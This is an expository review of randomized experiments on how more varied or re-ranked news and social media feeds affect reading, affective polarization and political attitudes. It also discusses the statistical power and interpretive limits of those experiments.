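The drawbacks of variety often appear immediately and the benefits later. *WatchLens* (2026) compared recommendations shown beside a video when they all came from the same category as that video and when they were spread evenly over five categories. People shown similar videos had longer sessions. Those shown varied videos went back to the main feed more often but left the platform at a comparable rate. A company that compared only session length would choose similar videos without knowing which group was more likely to return the following week.

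A benefit could take months to appear. Suppose, using invented numbers, that more varied lists immediately cut each subscriber's viewing by 1% but lower monthly cancellations from 5% to 4.9%. Total viewing would stay below the control group's for nine months and overtake it in the tenth. A two-week test would detect the loss but probably miss the gain, because reliably detecting such a small change in one month's cancellations takes about 740,000 people in each group.

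The same delay can hide harm. Holtz and colleagues saw more listening, but less variety in what each person played, within two weeks. If narrower listening eventually makes people leave, the company would lose them long after it had counted the extra streams. In Google's second experiment, a test that stopped after one week would have understated the harm.

Short tests can also exaggerate benefits when people click on something merely because it is unfamiliar, as may have happened at TV 2. A designer can plot the effect each week and run the test until the effect levels off, then give both groups the same list for another month or so. During that month, a service too small to detect changes in cancellations can still count how often people search, unprompted, for the kinds of item the tested list introduced.

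## Testing whether more varied feeds change attitudes

People may read more widely without changing what they think. To test for changes in attitude, researchers have randomly assigned people to different feeds and then surveyed them. Few of these experiments tested an academic diversity objective, such as calibration or one of the RADio metrics. Some changed the political leaning of the sources, others moved hostile posts up or down, and others switched a platform's ranking algorithm on or off. Each result is evidence about the specific change tested, not about variety in general.

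### From a list to an attitude

Suppose a news app adds an article in favour of a wealth tax to the feed of a reader who opposes one. The article can change her opinion only if she sees it (exposure), reads it properly (attention), takes its argument seriously instead of dismissing it as propaganda (interpretation), and finds the argument strong enough to outweigh what she already believes (attitude). If half of the readers who reached each of these four steps completed it, one reader in sixteen would change their mind. The article could also make some readers more opposed to the tax if it annoyed them.

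Researchers look for several kinds of change:

- Issue positions are opinions on policies, such as the minimum wage. Ideological polarization is how far these opinions lie from the middle, in either direction.
- Affective polarization is dislike of political opponents. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party's supporters on a feeling thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then subtract one rating from the other. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 35 has a gap of 40 points.
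- Tolerance is willingness to understand or accept opposing views.
- Knowledge is often a test, such as telling true headlines from false ones.

These outcomes can move separately. The reader might learn a lot about the wealth tax and dislike its supporters as much as ever.

### Changing the mix of viewpoints

*Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, by Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, comes closest to testing a viewpoint-diversity objective. For five weeks, people in German-speaking Switzerland used a news app that hid each article's outlet. One group's lists covered the whole political spectrum, with slightly more articles from the centre. Another group's lists matched each reader's own politics, and a control group saw the newest articles first. The researchers inferred an article's leaning from the politics of the people who read and liked it, not from its text. They recruited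 265 people and analysed data from 151, almost all of whom had used the app for at least three hours. Of these, 28 had diverse lists, 35 had matching lists and 88 were in the control group.

The diverse lists did change what people read. On average, readers' articles were further from their own politics than those of the other groups, although they did not notice any more variety. At the end, everyone rated the statement "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views" on a five-point scale. Heitz and colleagues report clearly higher tolerance with the diverse lists, especially among conservatives. Their regression puts the difference from the control group at

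1.44 − 2.57 × political position

where position runs from 0 (most conservative) to 1 (most liberal). This implies much greater tolerance among the most conservative readers, almost no difference in the middle (0.16 points), and lower tolerance among the most liberal (−1.12 points). For readers in the middle, lists that matched their own views did just as well (0.17 points).

These estimates are fragile because a comparison of 28 people with 88 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The researchers also asked about tolerance only once, so they can't show that anyone's tolerance changed. The lists made no detectable difference to political participation or to how knowledgeable people felt about politics.

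Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) ran larger experiments in Germany (1,786 people) and the United States (1,306 people), reported in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*. Participants saw six articles about migration at a time and picked one to read, over several rounds in a single session. One recommender suggested articles that people with similar politics had liked in an earlier survey. A balanced recommender took half of its suggestions from those articles and half from articles that people with different politics had liked. Both also favoured articles similar to the ones a participant had already picked. A control group got random suggestions.

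In both countries, the agreeable recommendations made moderates' opinions on migration slightly more polarized. The researchers measured political extremity from 1 (centre) to 6 (far left or far right). Their coefficients imply that ideological polarization rose by about 0.19 standard deviations at the centre and did not rise among the most extreme participants. But the difference between moderates and others was not statistically significant, so the experiments don't establish that moderates are more susceptible.

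The agreeable recommendations did not detectably change affective polarization. The balanced ones reduced it among German moderates, by about 5.5 points at the centre compared with random articles. The same equation implies that they increased it by about 2 points among the most extreme Germans. In the United States, the balanced recommendations had no significant effect, but the margin of error for the least extreme Americans was more than 8 points either way, so a change as large as the German one is quite possible there.

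It is also unclear whether balance caused the German result, because many readers undid the balance by choosing congenial articles (those their own side liked). Left-wing Germans read an average of 2.84 congenial articles out of five with the agreeable recommender and 2.82 with the balanced one, compared with 1.22 with random suggestions. Only right-wing participants read clearly fewer congenial articles with the balanced recommender than with the agreeable one (1.34 versus 2.49 in Germany, and 2.04 versus 4.84 in the United States). For most groups, then, the experiment compared two sets of mostly congenial reading with a random one.

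Video recommendations have attracted more alarm than news lists because critics have accused YouTube of radicalizing its viewers. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In three of them, participants watched a starting video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a list of four suggestions. One group got three suggestions from the same side as the last video and one from the other side, while the other group got two from each side. An average session lasted 23 minutes.

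The researchers measured opinions on an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Slanted suggestions shifted this index significantly in only two cases, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question. Affective polarization did not change detectably. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that increasingly extreme videos radicalize people. Participants watched fixed sequences of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and their opinions did not differ detectably between the two.

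However, the slanted suggestions barely changed what people watched. They raised the share of like-minded videos people chose by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives, which is between a quarter and half of a video per person over four choices. Changing the starting video had a clearer effect. With slanted suggestions, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative opinions than those who started with a liberal one.

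*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a much longer experiment on real feeds. For three months around the 2020 US presidential election, the researchers moved down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning, whatever the subject. The experiment included 23,377 Facebook users, about half of them in a control group. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw.

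This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The estimate was within 0.03 standard deviations of zero for seven of the eight, and the researchers could confidently rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations in either direction for all eight. They also found no significant effect in any of the 272 subgroup comparisons they had planned.

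The change was a limited test of exposure to opposing views. Sources from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed, because most of the replacement content came from politically neutral sources. A typical user in the treated group saw 255 items a day, so this was about 16 more from the other side than in the control group. Political content makes up about 7% of what the median Facebook user sees. If that share applied to the extra items, treated participants saw roughly one more political post from the other side each day.

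### Whether opposing views backfire

Some researchers worry that seeing opposing views hardens people's opinions. Bail and colleagues (2018) found evidence of this in an experiment. They paid Democrats and Republicans to spend a month following an automated Twitter account that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and media organisations on the other side. Republicans became more conservative, by 0.11 standard deviations on the most cautious estimate and 0.59 for those who complied fully. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant.

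Later experiments took different approaches and mostly did not find the same hardening. Levy (2021) asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced affective polarization by 0.96 points on the thermometer. Facebook users in the study by Nyhan and colleagues also saw more from the other side and did not become more polarized on average, though the researchers could not quite rule out an effect as small as the cautious estimate for Republicans.

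The type of message may explain the difference. A Republican who follows an account full of posts by Democratic politicians sees partisan argument, while one who subscribes to a left-leaning newspaper also sees ordinary reporting. None of these experiments compared the two directly.

Backlash may still occur in part of the audience. The balanced recommender in Germany seems to have reduced hostility among moderates but increased it among people at the extremes, and the Swiss coefficients imply lower tolerance among the most liberal readers. Both patterns depend on small numbers of people at the ends of a scale, where a straight-line model is least reliable. A team that tests opposing views should plan to compare moderates with committed partisans and recruit enough of each, because opposite reactions in the two groups could average out to near zero.

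### Changing the tone or the whole algorithm

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) varied how much hostility people saw in their feeds, rather than which viewpoints. During the 2024 US election campaign, they used a browser extension to re-rank the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. The extension identified posts that expressed hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic measures, then moved them down for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer than a control group, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

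This is evidence that a change in ranking can affect feelings within days, but it does not show that a wider range of viewpoints has that effect. A feed can be polite or full of insults whether it contains every position on immigration or only one.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested a much broader change in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching it off for them and switching it on for the others.

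Switching the algorithm on moved an index of users' opinions on policies and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of users who were switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Neither change had a significant effect on affective polarization or party loyalty.

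Lasting changes in whom people follow may explain why the effect went only one way. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and those who switched it on became more likely to follow these activists. A user who later returned to the chronological feed would still see posts from the accounts they had followed. Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out another explanation, that people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves react differently to new content. They adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but not for traits such as a desire for control.

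The experiment can't show which part of the algorithm mattered. Besides promoting conservative posts, the algorithm cut the share of posts from news outlets from 26.7% to 11.3% and favoured posts with nearly five times as many likes. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed during the 2020 election, is equally hard to interpret. It found no effect on polarization, but Ludwig and colleagues point out that the chronological feed brought more hate speech and untrustworthy news as well as more variety. A benefit from the variety could have cancelled out harm from the other changes.

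### Five rankings in one trial

The trial by Stray and colleagues compared five feed rankings under the same conditions. It included 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer, and a browser extension changed their feeds on all three. The researchers chose two of the rankings themselves and three through a competition. Several used a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that appeal to people on both sides of a political divide.

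The main measure of affective polarization combined the thermometer gap with a question about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. Negative numbers in the table mean less polarization, in standard deviations, and the intervals follow from the standard errors that the researchers give:

| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on polarization | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
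| Uprank bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.052 to 0.022 |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | Also moved down insults, outrage and similar content | −0.042 | −0.075 to −0.009 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.057 to 0.017 |
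| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.046 to 0.024 |
| Add news | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets on the left, right and centre, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 | −0.077 to −0.011 |
| All five combined | | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |

All five estimates point towards less polarization, but only two are statistically significant, and the data don't show that any ranking is better than another. The gap between the best and worst estimates is 0.033, which could easily arise by chance. The evidence for the combined effect on polarization is also not very strong, because the effect would not be significant after a strict correction for testing the ten main outcomes the researchers had named in advance.

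The gap between the parties on the thermometer alone narrowed by 1.5 points, with an interval from 3.0 points narrower to 0.1 points wider. Stray and colleagues compare this with the rise in American affective polarization of about 0.6 points a year, so the trial would have reversed two and a half years of that rise. They also compare it with the two points that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that earlier experiment measured only warmth towards the other party. People in the trial seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither change was significant by itself.

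People in the trial did not become more empathetic towards the other party, less supportive of political violence or better informed. Adding news to their feeds did not improve their scores on a quiz about recent headlines. People who saw added news or posts that challenged stereotypes reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. Their scores on an index of good and bad experiences fell by 0.068 and 0.064 standard deviations respectively. The ranking that moved toxic posts down reduced polarization about as much as adding news did, and it did not significantly lower scores on this index.

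The trial lasted six months, but people had new rankings for only about three to four months before the final survey. The estimates also average that survey with one from the week before the election. Three of the rankings started on Facebook on 21 October, just over a week before the pre-election survey began. Only 53% of participants answered at least one of the two follow-up surveys, though the share did not differ detectably between the groups.

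### Which effects the results exclude

A statistically non-significant result is compatible with a range of effects, and that range differs widely between these experiments. The thermometer gap in the 2026 trial had a standard deviation of 35 points, so the limit of 0.12 standard deviations in the Facebook study is about 4 points on that scale. The Facebook study therefore rules out an average effect as large as 5.4 points, the mean that Stray and colleagues cite from a review of other attempts to reduce polarization, most of them one-off interventions.

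That more cautious limit does not exclude an effect of one or two points. However, Nyhan and colleagues calculate that in their sample they could have detected a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations, or about 0.7 points. A two-point benefit from reducing like-minded sources is therefore unlikely.

The published figures imply that turning off X's algorithm changed opinions by between −0.03 and 0.06 standard deviations, where positive numbers mean more conservative views. Turning it on shifted opinions by 0.12, and this range rules out a full reversal of that shift. Turning it on probably changed a combined measure of party loyalty and affective polarization by no more than 0.04 in either direction.

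The YouTube-like experiments rule out all but small average shifts within a session, but they don't rule out strong effects on a few people. If 1% of viewers moved halfway across the opinion scale and nobody else moved, the average would change by 0.005, far too little for these experiments to detect. The experiments also don't rule out effects that take months or years to build up, or effects on topics where people have weaker opinions.

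Small studies can rule out only large changes in attitudes. To detect a 1.5-point change in the thermometer gap reliably, a simple comparison needs about 8,500 people in each group. If researchers also ask everyone the same question beforehand and the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, they need about 3,100 per group. A news outlet with 200 volunteers could detect only a much larger change, so it would do better to use reading behaviour as its main outcome and measure attitudes only to check for serious harm.

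### Why the effects are small

Part of the explanation may be that researchers changed people's feeds too little. This fits the viewpoint experiments, which added about one political post a day on Facebook and at most half a video on the YouTube-like site. In the 2026 trial, participants averaged only 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser, and the extension could not change what they saw on their phones. But this can't be the whole explanation, since ten days of re-ranking on X was enough to change people's feelings.

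Experiments may also be too short, although longer ones haven't found larger effects so far. The ten-day experiment found a larger effect than either the trial that lasted several months or the three-month Facebook study, but these studies changed different things. No experiment has measured the effect of many years of use. The people whose feeds researchers made more varied had usually been on the platform for a long time, which had already influenced their choice of friends and accounts. The lasting follows on X suggest that changing the ranking later may not undo such effects. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and they warn that an increase might have had a larger effect.

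Even a large change to one feed alters only a small part of what people hear, particularly during a presidential election, because they learn much of what they know about politics from television, friends and other websites. Readers could also have hidden an effect by visiting more like-minded outlets elsewhere to make up for the missing posts. The Facebook study found no sign of this, and ruled out a change of more than 0.07 standard deviations in their reported use of such outlets.

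Some attitudes are also harder to change than others. People form party loyalties over decades, but they may have no settled opinion about a new investigation or a foreign leader. This matches the results from X, where views on current events shifted but party loyalty did not. A designer who wants to help readers understand a pension reform should therefore ask them about pensions, because their feeling-thermometer ratings of the two parties might not change even if they learned a great deal.

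One explanation is that varying the sources is the wrong way to reduce hostility. Seeing insulting posts may do more to make people dislike their opponents than never hearing from them does. On Facebook, cutting like-minded sources by a third lowered the share of uncivil content only from 3.15% to 2.81%. Piccardi and colleagues directly changed how much hostile content people saw and found an effect. In the 2026 trial, the ranking that moved toxic posts down had a larger estimated effect than the one that only moved constructive posts up.

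The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. The difference between those two rankings could be due to chance, and adding news reduced polarization just as much without removing anything hostile. A better test would compare four groups whose feeds had more varied viewpoints, less hostility, both changes or neither. Researchers could then estimate the effect of each change separately and see whether people respond better to opposing views when those views come without insults.

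Finally, all these experiments changed the feeds of a small fraction of users, so writers and politicians had no reason to behave differently. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because people who want an audience would post more constructive content. But creators could also learn to imitate whatever a bridging classifier rewards without becoming more constructive. Feedback between rankings and users can also be harmful. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found in a controlled experiment that audiences became more divided and consumed more extreme content when popularity rankings rewarded engagement and were personalized. To measure these reactions, a platform could introduce a new ranking in some regions before others and compare what people in the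 two groups of regions post and think.
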